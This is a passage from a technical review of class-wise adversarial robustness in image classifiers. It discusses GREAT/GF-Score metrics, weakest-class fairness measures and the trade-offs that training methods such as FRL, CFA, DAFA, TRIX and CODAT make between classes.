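Here $f_j(x)$ is the model's confidence in class $j$, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $y$ is the true class. The constant is about 1.25. If a model gives a cat image a confidence of 0.7 for cat and 0.3 for dog, the next most likely class, the score is about 0.50. Li and colleagues interpret this as a certified distance, meaning that no perturbation of ℓ2 length below 0.50 can change the prediction. The GREAT Score of a model is the average of $g$ over many images. Because it requires no attack, computing it was 800 to 2,000 times faster per image than running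 AutoAttack in their tests.

A misclassified image scores zero because an attacker doesn't need to change it, so the class average mixes accuracy with stability. This average is the class's clean accuracy multiplied by the average score of its correctly classified images, just as robust accuracy is clean accuracy multiplied by $1 - \mathrm{ASR}_k$. For example, a model that recognises 60 of 100 cats with a score of 0.50 each has the same class average, 0.30, as a model that recognises all 100 with a score of 0.30 each.

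GF-Score sorts the images by true class and averages $g$ within each one. With $n_k$ images in class $k$ and $N$ in total, the overall score is

$$\hat\Omega = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\,\hat\Omega_k$$

The paper confirms on 22 models, with zero numerical error, that the overall score is a weighted average of the class scores. This must be true of any average over all images. The weights depend only on the test set, so unlike the pooled ASR, the overall score cannot improve when every class gets worse.

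The score is not a certified distance for each image. Dividing the logits by a temperature, as Temperature-PGD does, changes the score without changing the predictions or which perturbations succeed. Suppose a two-class model gives an image a logit of 2 for the true class and 1 for the other. At a temperature of 1, the confidences are 0.73 and 0.27 and the score is 0.58. At a temperature of 0.1, which GF-Score uses for its calibrated ImageNet results, the score is 1.25. If the temperature is low enough, nearly every correctly classified image scores about 1.25, yet AutoAttack changes many correct predictions on RobustBench models with perturbations no longer than 0.5. The proof by Li and colleagues concerns an average over generated images, so it cannot guarantee a distance for any single image.

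The score can still be a useful estimate. Li and colleagues compared it with the size of the perturbations found by the CW attack, which searches for the smallest perturbation that succeeds. The average score was below the average perturbation size for all 17 CIFAR-10 models they tested.

Within one model, the score can also show which groups are weaker. Li and colleagues applied it to gender prediction by DeepFace, a face-analysis system. The score was 0.763 for faces with eyeglasses and 0.969 for faces without, and robust accuracy under Square Attack was 65.8% and 89.0%, respectively. Between young and old faces, the group with the lower score also had the lower robust accuracy. These checks cover only one system, but comparisons within a model are plausibly more reliable than comparisons between models, whose confidences may be on different scales.

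To make models' scores more comparable, GF-Score sets the temperature so that the ranking of models by score matches their ranking by clean accuracy as closely as possible. On CIFAR-10, this raised the rank correlation with RobustBench from 0.66 to 0.87, where 1 means identical order. The method assumes that more robust models also have higher clean accuracy, but on RobustBench, TRADES has higher robust accuracy and lower clean accuracy than Mądry and colleagues' model.

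### Are more robust models more unequal?

GF-Score covers 17 CIFAR-10 models and 5 ImageNet models. Besides finding cat weakest in 13 of the 17, it found that automobile had the highest score in 10, horse in 5 and truck in 2. The paper also concludes that more robust models tend to be more unequal. Its evidence is the range, which generally rises with a model's overall score. Its tables also give the Gini coefficient, which points the other way:

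| Model | RobustBench accuracy | GREAT Score | Weakest class | Range | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Augustin_WRN_ext | 78.79% | 0.526 | 0.335 | 0.319 | 0.105 |
| Augustin2020 | 72.91% | 0.488 | 0.218 | 0.435 | 0.142 |
| Engstrom2019 | 69.24% | 0.126 | 0.024 | 0.234 | 0.327 |
| Wu2020 | 73.66% | 0.105 | 0.047 | 0.111 | 0.194 |

Augustin_WRN_ext has the highest overall score of the 17 models and the lowest Gini coefficient. Engstrom2019 has a much lower overall score and the highest Gini coefficient, although its range is smaller.

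Across all 17 models, the overall score has a rank correlation of +0.90 with the range and −0.81 with the Gini coefficient. For the five ImageNet models, the correlations are +0.9 and −0.9. More robust models therefore tend to have larger absolute differences between classes but smaller relative ones.

Part of the correlation with the range is automatic. If one model's confidence gaps are all twice as large as another's, both its overall score and its range are twice as large. Ranking the CIFAR-10 models by their RobustBench accuracy under AutoAttack avoids this. The correlation with the range then falls to +0.60, while the correlation with the Gini coefficient is −0.67. The claim that robustness comes with inequality therefore depends on the choice of measure. These correlations also compare models that differ in architecture and training data, so they don't show what would happen if a developer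 made one model more robust.

GF-Score ranks the CIFAR-10 models by the range of their per-class scores, and describes Wu2020, with the smallest range, as the fairest and Augustin2020, with the largest, as the most unequal. But the weakest class of Augustin2020 scores higher (0.218) than the strongest class of Wu2020 (0.158). If the scores measured robustness accurately, every class would be more robust with Augustin2020 than with Wu2020.

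The scores probably don't measure protection accurately enough to compare the two models. Both have similar RobustBench accuracies, and Li and colleagues found that the CW attack needed slightly larger perturbations on average to break Wu2020 than the other model (1.369 against 1.285). Wu2020's low scores may therefore reflect low confidence more than weak protection, and its small range may have the same cause. A tester would have to attack both models to find out which protects cats better.

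### The levelling-down objection

A model with 100% robust error in every class has no spread across classes, so its range and variance are zero. Xu and colleagues' normally trained network was one such model. The Gini coefficient of robust accuracy is undefined for these models.

Philosophers call this problem the levelling-down objection. If equality is good in itself, then making some people worse off and nobody better off would be an improvement in at least one respect. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) applies the objection to methods that close gaps between demographic groups by making a model perform worse for the better-off group without helping the other group. Image classes have no interests of their own, but the people who rely on the predictions do. Someone who needs a model to recognise cats gains nothing if it gets worse at recognising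 trucks.

A loss in a strong class is not levelling down if another class gains from it. Cats benefited when Tian and colleagues reduced the TRADES penalty for dogs, although one can dispute whether the trade was worthwhile.

One of GF-Score's own measures rewards levelling down. The fairness-penalised score subtracts half the range from the average class score:

$$\text{penalised score} = \bar\Omega - 0.5\,(\Omega_{\max} - \Omega_{\min})$$

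With ten classes, lowering the best class by 0.01 reduces the average by 0.001 and the penalty by 0.005, so the penalised score rises by 0.004, as long as that class remains the best. For Augustin2020, the best class is automobile at 0.652, followed by truck at 0.588. If a developer made the model worse on automobiles until the two classes were level, its penalised score would rise from 0.271 to 0.297, moving it from fifth place to fourth among the 17 models even though no class had improved.

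The effect is even stronger on ImageNet, where all five models have negative penalised scores, from −0.070 to −0.283. A model that misclassified every image would have an average and a range of zero, so it would rank first with a penalised score of zero.

The weakest-class score avoids this problem, because making a strong class worse cannot raise it. GF-Score suggests that a model should pass a fairness audit only if its weakest class is above a threshold chosen for the application. Mittelstadt and colleagues likewise propose setting a minimum acceptable rate for every group instead of requiring equal rates. This approach also suits security, because making other classes easier to attack doesn't hinder an attacker who targets the weakest class.

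The weakest-class score leaves out the other classes. It is 20% for both the first and last models in the four-class table, though their averages are 50% and 20%, so it should appear alongside the average. The range is still useful for describing how much an attacker gains by choosing the class, but it is a poor target for training.

### Noise in the weakest-class score

The weakest-class score is computed from the images of a single class, so it is much noisier than the average. Picking the lowest of several noisy scores also biases it downwards.

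*Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* shows how much can depend on one image. It proposes a "fairness elasticity coefficient" that compares a training method with a baseline:

$$\mathrm{FEC} = \exp\left(\frac{R_{\min} - R_{\min}^{\text{base}}}{R_{\min}^{\text{base}}} - \frac{\bar R^{\text{base}} - \bar R}{\bar R^{\text{base}}}\right)$$

Here $R_{\min}$ is the lowest robust accuracy of any class and $\bar R$ is the average. A value above 1 means the relative gain in the weakest class exceeds the relative loss in the average.

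One method it tests is CFOL, which *Revisiting adversarial training for the worst-performing class* (Pethick, Chrysos and Cevher, 2023) proposed to protect weak classes. On CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack, the baseline averaged 22.19% robust accuracy and classified 1 of 100 images correctly in its weakest class. CFOL averaged 20.74% and classified 2 of 100 correctly in its weakest class, which gives a coefficient of 2.55. With one fewer correct image in that class, the coefficient would have been about 0.94, and CFOL would have looked worse than the baseline.

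Averaging over several weak classes reduces the noise. For CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, which have only 100 and 50 test images per class, Zhao and colleagues and *FERD* (2025) report the average of the weakest 10% of classes. On CIFAR-100, this average covers ten classes and 1,000 images, so one image changes it by 0.1 points instead of 1, though the average is still biased downwards.

Averaging the weakest few classes can also reveal changes just above the minimum. On CIFAR-10, Pethick and colleagues report both the weakest class and the average of the weakest 20%, which is two classes. Standard adversarial training scored 23.5% and 24.0%, so its second-weakest class was at 24.5%. LCVaR, which gives weak classes more weight, scored 24.4% and 26.75%, so its second-weakest class was at 29.1%. Compared with standard training, LCVaR raised the weakest-class score by only 0.9 points but the second-weakest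 by 4.6.

GF-Score uses Hoeffding's inequality to limit the sampling error in its class scores. The inequality applies to any average of independent values with a known minimum and maximum, here 0 and 1.25. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, every class average is within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\pi \ln(2K/\delta)}{4\,n}}$$

of its true value, where $K$ is the number of classes and $n$ is the number of images in each. For the range, which depends on two class averages, the bound is twice as wide. At 95% confidence, the bounds are:

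| | Each class score | Range |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: 10 classes, 1,000 images each | ±0.07 | ±0.14 |
| ImageNet: 1,000 classes, 50 images each | ±0.41 | ±0.82 |

On CIFAR-10, Wu2020's range of 0.111 is smaller than its margin of error, so the bound does not rule out equal true scores for all ten classes. But the bound is very conservative for a model like this one, because it allows for scores spread anywhere from 0 to 1.25. If the scores within each class had a standard deviation of 0.1, an ordinary 95% margin corrected for ten classes would be about 0.01.

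On ImageNet, GF-Score puts the bound for the range at about 0.35, but its formula gives 0.82. The measured ranges, from 1.13 to 1.23, exceed even the larger bound, so the classes do differ. The bound gives much less information about which class is weakest. Two of the five models have a weakest-class score of 0.000, and GF-Score concludes that at least one class has no certified robustness. The margin on a single class's score is 0.41, however, so that class's true score could be well above zero. Reducing the margin to the 0.07 achieved on CIFAR-10 would take about 1,700 images per class, or 1.7 million in total.

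## What happens to each class when training protects the weakest

Ordinary adversarial training lowers the average loss, regardless of which classes improve. Since 2021, researchers have tried to protect the weakest class by changing the weights, perturbation budgets, labels or attacks used in training. Nearly all of these methods raise robust accuracy in the weakest class, and most lower it in other classes.

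### Trading dogs for cats

The clearest example of one class gaining robustness while another loses it is Tian and colleagues' experiment with TRADES, which lowered the penalty weight for dog images and changed nothing else. Robust accuracy rose by 7.4 points on cats and fell by 8.9 on dogs, or about 1.2 points lost on dogs for each point gained on cats. The net loss of 1.5 points would lower the average over ten classes by only 0.15 points if the other eight stayed the same. With a smaller penalty for unstable predictions on dog images, the network probably labeled more of the images that resemble both animals as cats.

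### Class weights and budgets

Fair Robust Learning (FRL), which Xu and colleagues proposed in 2021, fine-tunes an adversarially trained network. When a class trails the average by more than a set threshold, FRL increases that class's weight in the loss. It can also enlarge the perturbation budget for the class's training images, which trains the network to keep its predictions stable over a larger region around each image.

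CFA, from Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023), sets a separate budget and penalty strength for each class. Because the weakest class's accuracy can jump from one epoch to the next, CFA also averages the network's weights over many epochs. It leaves out epochs in which the weakest class scores too low on validation images.

WAT, also from 2023, replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst class:

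$$\min_\theta\; \max_k\; R_k$$

where $R_k$ is the average loss of class $k$ under attack. Training only on the current worst class could make the network swing from one class to another. WAT therefore uses the Hedge algorithm, which keeps a weight for every class and increases it faster the higher the loss of that class.

DAFA, a 2024 method by Lee and colleagues, moves weight from the easier class in each pair to the harder one, and moves more when the two are more similar. Suppose a network gives dog images an average probability of 0.5 for dog, and gives cat images 0.4 for cat and 0.2 for dog. DAFA moves 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 from dog to cat, which lowers dog's weight from 1 to 0.90 and raises cat's from 1 to 1.10. It moves almost no weight from truck to cat, because the network rarely confuses the two. DAFA also scales each class's perturbation budget by its weight.

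Medi and colleagues compared these four methods with their own, TRIX, on CIFAR-10. They trained each ResNet-18 network five times and attacked it with an adaptive version of AutoAttack at 8/255. The last two columns below follow from their figures:

| Training | Clean average | Robust average | Weakest class, robust | Pooled ASR | Other nine classes, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 82.17% | 49.74% | 23.11% | 39.5% | – |
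| FRL | 82.89% | 45.32% | 26.71% | 45.3% | lost at least 47.8 points |
| CFA | 79.65% | 50.81% | 26.89% | 36.2% | gained at most 6.9 points |
| WAT | 79.97% | 46.16% | 28.81% | 42.3% | lost at least 41.5 points |
| DAFA | 81.90% | 49.45% | 30.20% | 39.6% | lost at least 10.0 points |
| TRIX | 82.68% | 49.09% | 32.65% | 40.6% | lost at least 16.0 points |

The last column shows how much the other classes lost. With DAFA, for example, the ten classes together lost 2.9 points although the weakest gained at least 7.1, so the other nine lost a combined total of at least 10.0.

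FRL and WAT raised the lowest score by only 3.6 and 5.7 points, and lowered the scores of the other classes by an average of more than four points per class. DAFA lowered the other classes' scores much less for each point it added to the lowest score, at a ratio close to the one between cats and dogs in Tian and colleagues' experiment. CFA is the only method in the table that raised the robust average and lowered the pooled attack success rate (ASR), but its clean accuracy fell by 2.5 points.

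### Class-optimal distribution training

CODAT, the method that *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* proposes, calculates the class weights with a formula. It considers every set of weights within a chosen distance η of equal weights and trains against the worst of them. This is equivalent to minimising

$$\bar R + \sqrt{\eta\,\mathrm{Var}(R_k)}$$

where $\bar R$ is the average of the class losses and the variance is taken across the $K$ classes. The corresponding weights are

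$$w_k = \frac{1}{K}\left(1 + \sqrt{\frac{\eta}{\mathrm{Var}(R_k)}}\,(R_k - \bar R)\right)$$

Suppose four classes have losses of 0.5, 1, 1 and 1.5, with a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.125. If η is also 0.125, the weights are 0.125, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.375, so the hardest class counts three times as much as the easiest.

A larger η makes the weights more unequal. At η = 0.5, the easiest class has a weight of zero, and above that its weight is negative. Training could then lower the objective by making the classifier worse on the easiest class, which can happen when variance is penalized. The paper uses values of η below 1 and reports that training often fails when η is large.

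On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, CODAT changed these results compared with standard adversarial training:

| | Standard | CODAT |
|---|---|---|
| Clean average | 83.81% | 80.62% |
| Robust average, AutoAttack | 47.01% | 46.57% |
| Weakest class, AutoAttack | 18.8% | 32.3% |

The other nine classes lost at least 17.9 points of robust accuracy in total, an average of about two each. The formerly weakest class became more stable. Its attack success rate (ASR) was at least 71.3% under standard training, because no class had a clean accuracy below 65.4%. Its ASR under CODAT was at most 67.7%, even assuming the network recognised every clean image of the class.

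CODAT's advantage over WAT is less certain. In the same test, WAT scored 30.9% on its weakest class, only 14 images in 1,000 behind CODAT, and its average robust accuracy was slightly higher.

### Sharper labels for hard classes

Zhao and colleagues change the labels instead of the weights. Their method, anti-bias soft label distillation (ABSLD), trains a small "student" network to match the probabilities that a larger robust "teacher" gives each image. As in Temperature-PGD, dividing the logits by a lower temperature concentrates the probabilities.

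After each epoch, ABSLD lowers the temperature for classes in which the student's loss is above average and raises it for the others. Hard classes therefore get sharper labels, which pull the student more strongly towards the right answer. Zhao and colleagues also combined this with larger weights and then larger budgets for hard classes. They used a ResNet-18 student on CIFAR-10 and tested it with AutoAttack:

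| Training | Robust average | Weakest class | Other nine classes, total |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSLAD (the same distillation without class temperatures) | 51.25% | 25.5% | – |
| ABSLD | 50.25% | 31.0% | lost at least 15.5 points |
| ABSLD with class weights | 49.96% | 31.8% | lost at least 19.2 points |
| ABSLD with class weights and budgets | 49.17% | 35.0% | lost at least 30.3 points |

Each addition helps the weakest class and lowers the average. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between overall robustness and fairness remains. But ABSLD helps more than one class, since four of the harder classes improved by varying amounts under PGD.

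*FERD* covers distillation when the original training images are unavailable and a generator has to create new ones. It makes the generator produce more images of the classes that are easiest to attack. On CIFAR-10 with MobileNet-V2, a small network, this improved the weakest class by 15.1% under the single-step attack FGSM but by only 6.4% under AutoAttack.

### Different attacks for different classes

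TRIX, the last method in Medi and colleagues' table, keeps DAFA's approach to weights and budgets and also varies the type of attack used in training. It uses the usual untargeted attack for weak classes and a usually weaker attack, targeted at a randomly chosen wrong class, for strong ones. Medi and colleagues based this on a comparison in which training with targeted attacks alone did slightly better on automobiles, airplanes and trucks, but worse on cats and dogs.

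They also tested the components separately, using PGD on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Robust average | Weakest class |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 54.46% | 26.80% |
| TRADES with mixed attacks | 53.86% | 28.23% |
| DAFA | 54.16% | 36.50% |
| TRIX | 53.21% | 38.90% |

Mixing the attacks raised the weakest class's robustness by 1.4 points when used alone and by 2.4 points when added to DAFA. Most of TRIX's improvement over TRADES therefore comes from the weights and budgets. Mixing lowered average robustness by about a point compared with DAFA.

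On CIFAR-100, TRIX raised robust accuracy on the weakest class from 1.49% to 2.89% under AutoAttack, a gain of between one and two correct images in 100. An attacker who can choose among 100 classes would still find one almost unprotected. Robust accuracy on the weakest 10% of classes is a steadier measure. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, it was 5.6% with ABSLD and 3.7% with RSLAD, but the average over all classes was lower with ABSLD, at 25.39% compared with 26.46%.

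### Weakest in training, weakest in testing

Many methods that reweight classes use the training images to identify which class is weak. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization*, found that this can identify the wrong class. They adversarially trained a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 and ran AutoAttack on both the training and test images. The class with the lowest accuracy under attack was different in the two sets.

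They then compared how closely the order of the classes matched between the two sets after different kinds of fine-tuning. The match became worse after FRL and after FAAL, a reweighting method by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues. This is probably because a network can memorise the training images of a heavily weighted class without learning to protect new images of it. Similarly, Zhao and colleagues report that the gap between training loss and test loss was smaller in every class with their soft labels than with a method that reweights images.

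Jin and colleagues' own method uses the confusion matrix under attack, with one column for each true class and the correct predictions set to zero. Each column then adds up to the robust error of its class, so the largest column sum is the error of the weakest class. They penalise the matrix's spectral norm (its largest singular value) rather than reducing that sum directly. They prove that the weakest class's error on new data is at most a constant times the spectral norm on the training data, plus a term that depends on the network and the size of the training set. In a million random matrices with ten classes, the constant never had to exceed 1.16.

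The spectral norm also depends on which wrong classes the network predicts. Suppose three of four classes each have a robust error of 40% and the fourth has none. If the network misclassifies all the errors as the fourth class, the norm is 0.4 × √3, or 0.69. If it misclassifies each class's errors as a different class, the norm is 0.4. The penalty therefore discourages wrong predictions from concentrating on one class, even when the robust error of every class stays the same.

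Error counts have no useful gradient, so training uses a loss for each pair of true and predicted classes, weighted by the pair's effect on the norm. This is still a form of reweighting that relies on the training images, but it works on pairs of classes.

Jin and colleagues fine-tuned two WideResNet-34-10 networks, one trained with TRADES and one with TRADES plus adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which perturbs the network's weights during training as well as the images. They report these results under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10:

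| Training | Average | Weakest class | Strongest class | Other nine classes, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 52.51% | 23.2% | 77.1% | – |
| … then FRL | 49.97% | 35.4% | 75.7% | lost at least 37.6 points |
| … then FAAL | 52.45% | 35.4% | 77.5% | lost at least 12.8 points |
| … then Jin and colleagues' method | 53.46% | 36.3% | 78.5% | lost at least 3.6 points |
| TRADES with AWP | 56.18% | 25.8% | 77.6% | – |
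| … then FRL | 46.50% | 27.7% | 72.8% | lost at least 98.7 points |
| … then FAAL | 53.93% | 37.0% | 76.2% | lost at least 33.7 points |
| … then Jin and colleagues' method | 54.65% | 37.0% | 76.9% | lost at least 26.5 points |

Starting from TRADES, their method raised the average score by almost a point, but at least one class's score fell. The lowest and highest scores both rose, while the eight scores between them fell by 5.0 points in total. The losses were therefore probably in the middle classes, and a table of only averages and extremes doesn't show them.

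On the network trained with AWP, FRL raised the lowest class score by 1.9 points but lowered the other nine by about 11 points each. Part of that loss may come from dropping AWP during fine-tuning, since FAAL without AWP lowered the average to 49.87%, about four points below FAAL with AWP.

The mismatch between training and test images doesn't seem to limit reweighting much in practice. FAAL's weakest class was only 0.9 points behind the weakest class under Jin and colleagues' method in the first comparison, and the two were level in the second.

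### Larger margins for varied classes

*Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addresses differences in accuracy between classes when there is no attack. A normally trained ResNet-50 correctly classifies every test image in its best ImageNet class but only 16% in its worst. Zhu and colleagues attribute such gaps to hard classes having more varied features, and they make the network separate those classes more clearly from the rest.

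Their loss for an image of class $y$ is

$$\ln\left[1 + \sum_{j \neq y} \exp\left(\frac{z_j - z_y}{\gamma_y}\right)\right]$$

where $z_j$ is the logit of class $j$ and $\gamma_y$ is the margin setting for the true class. With only two classes and a setting of 1, the true class's logit must lead by about 2.3 for the loss to fall to 0.1. With a setting of 1.5, it must lead by about 3.4. The method gives larger settings to classes with more varied features, and a second term in the loss draws the features of each class closer together.

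Zhu and colleagues report clear gains for hard classes and moderate gains for easy ones across seven datasets. When Jin and colleagues applied their method to normal training on ImageNet, accuracy rose from 59.4% to 62.3% on the hard classes but fell from 81.1% to 79.6% on the intermediate classes and from 93.1% to 91.5% on the easy ones. Overall accuracy stayed at 77.8%.

Zhu and colleagues' result may not hold under adversarial training. Lee and colleagues found that, on CIFAR-10, a class's robust accuracy was related to its distance from other classes but not to its variance. Margins based on variance could therefore favour the wrong classes under attack.

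### Does the average have to fall?

Researchers disagree about whether protecting weak classes must reduce average robustness. If a network already has the lowest possible average robust error, any gain for a weak class must be offset by losses in other classes. Real networks are not at that point, because they are trained to minimise a loss on training images rather than the number of errors on new ones. A method that favours weak classes may therefore also improve the network overall.

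Several results support the trade-off. Jin and colleagues report that Ma, Wang and Liu found a trade-off in 2022 and showed that training with a larger perturbation budget increases the variance between classes. In Zhao and colleagues' work, the average fell with each measure they added for the weak classes. The drop can be much larger when the groups are not classes. When Rivas and Frank tightened their limit on the difference between men's and women's predicted incomes, the balanced accuracy of logistic regression under attack fell from 70.67% to 58.98%.

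*Fairness is essential for robustness* (Mou, Yue and colleagues, 2025) reports gains in both average robustness and the robustness of the weakest class. Its method, FairAT, works on individual images instead of whole classes. It identifies hard training images by their high loss and uses data augmentation to make them more diverse. For a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, FairAT improved average robustness by 2.13% and that of the weakest class by 4.50%. If these are percentage points, a gain of 4.5 points in one of the ten classes would add only 0.45 to the average, so other classes almost certainly improved as well.

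CFA also raised both average and weakest-class accuracy under AutoAttack in three separate comparisons with TRADES, by Medi, Zhao, Jin and their respective colleagues. The average rose by 1.1 to 2.2 points and the weakest class by 0.8 to 5.8 points, while clean accuracy fell by 2.2 to 2.8 points.

Whether a method appears to raise the average often depends on the baseline. ABSLD's average is 2.1 points higher than that of TRADES, but 1.0 point lower than that of RSLAD, which uses the same teacher. RSLAD is the fairer baseline for testing the class temperatures, because distillation itself improves robustness.

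A weak baseline also leaves more room to improve both the average and the weakest class. On a WideResNet-28-10, TRIX raised the average from 50.12% to 52.13% and the weakest class from 24.10% to 34.56%. But the somewhat deeper TRADES network that Jin and colleagues used already averaged 52.51%. Their method raised the average for that network and lowered it for the stronger one trained with AWP. For two networks trained with a million extra synthetic images, the average went from 61.04% to 61.06% and from 63.34% to 62.98%, while the weakest class gained 2.5 and 3.5 points.

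The results can also depend on the attack. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* tested FRL on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. Under a 100-step PGD attack, FRL seemed to improve on standard adversarial training, raising the average from 53.18% to 54.48% and the weakest class from 35.78% to 39.16%. Under AutoAttack, the weakest class gained only 1.3 points and the average fell slightly, from 47.27% to 47.02%.

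The evidence doesn't support a fixed trade-off between accuracy on the weakest class and average accuracy. In these comparisons, the better recent methods raise the weakest class's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by roughly 5 to 13 points and usually change the average by less than two points in either direction.
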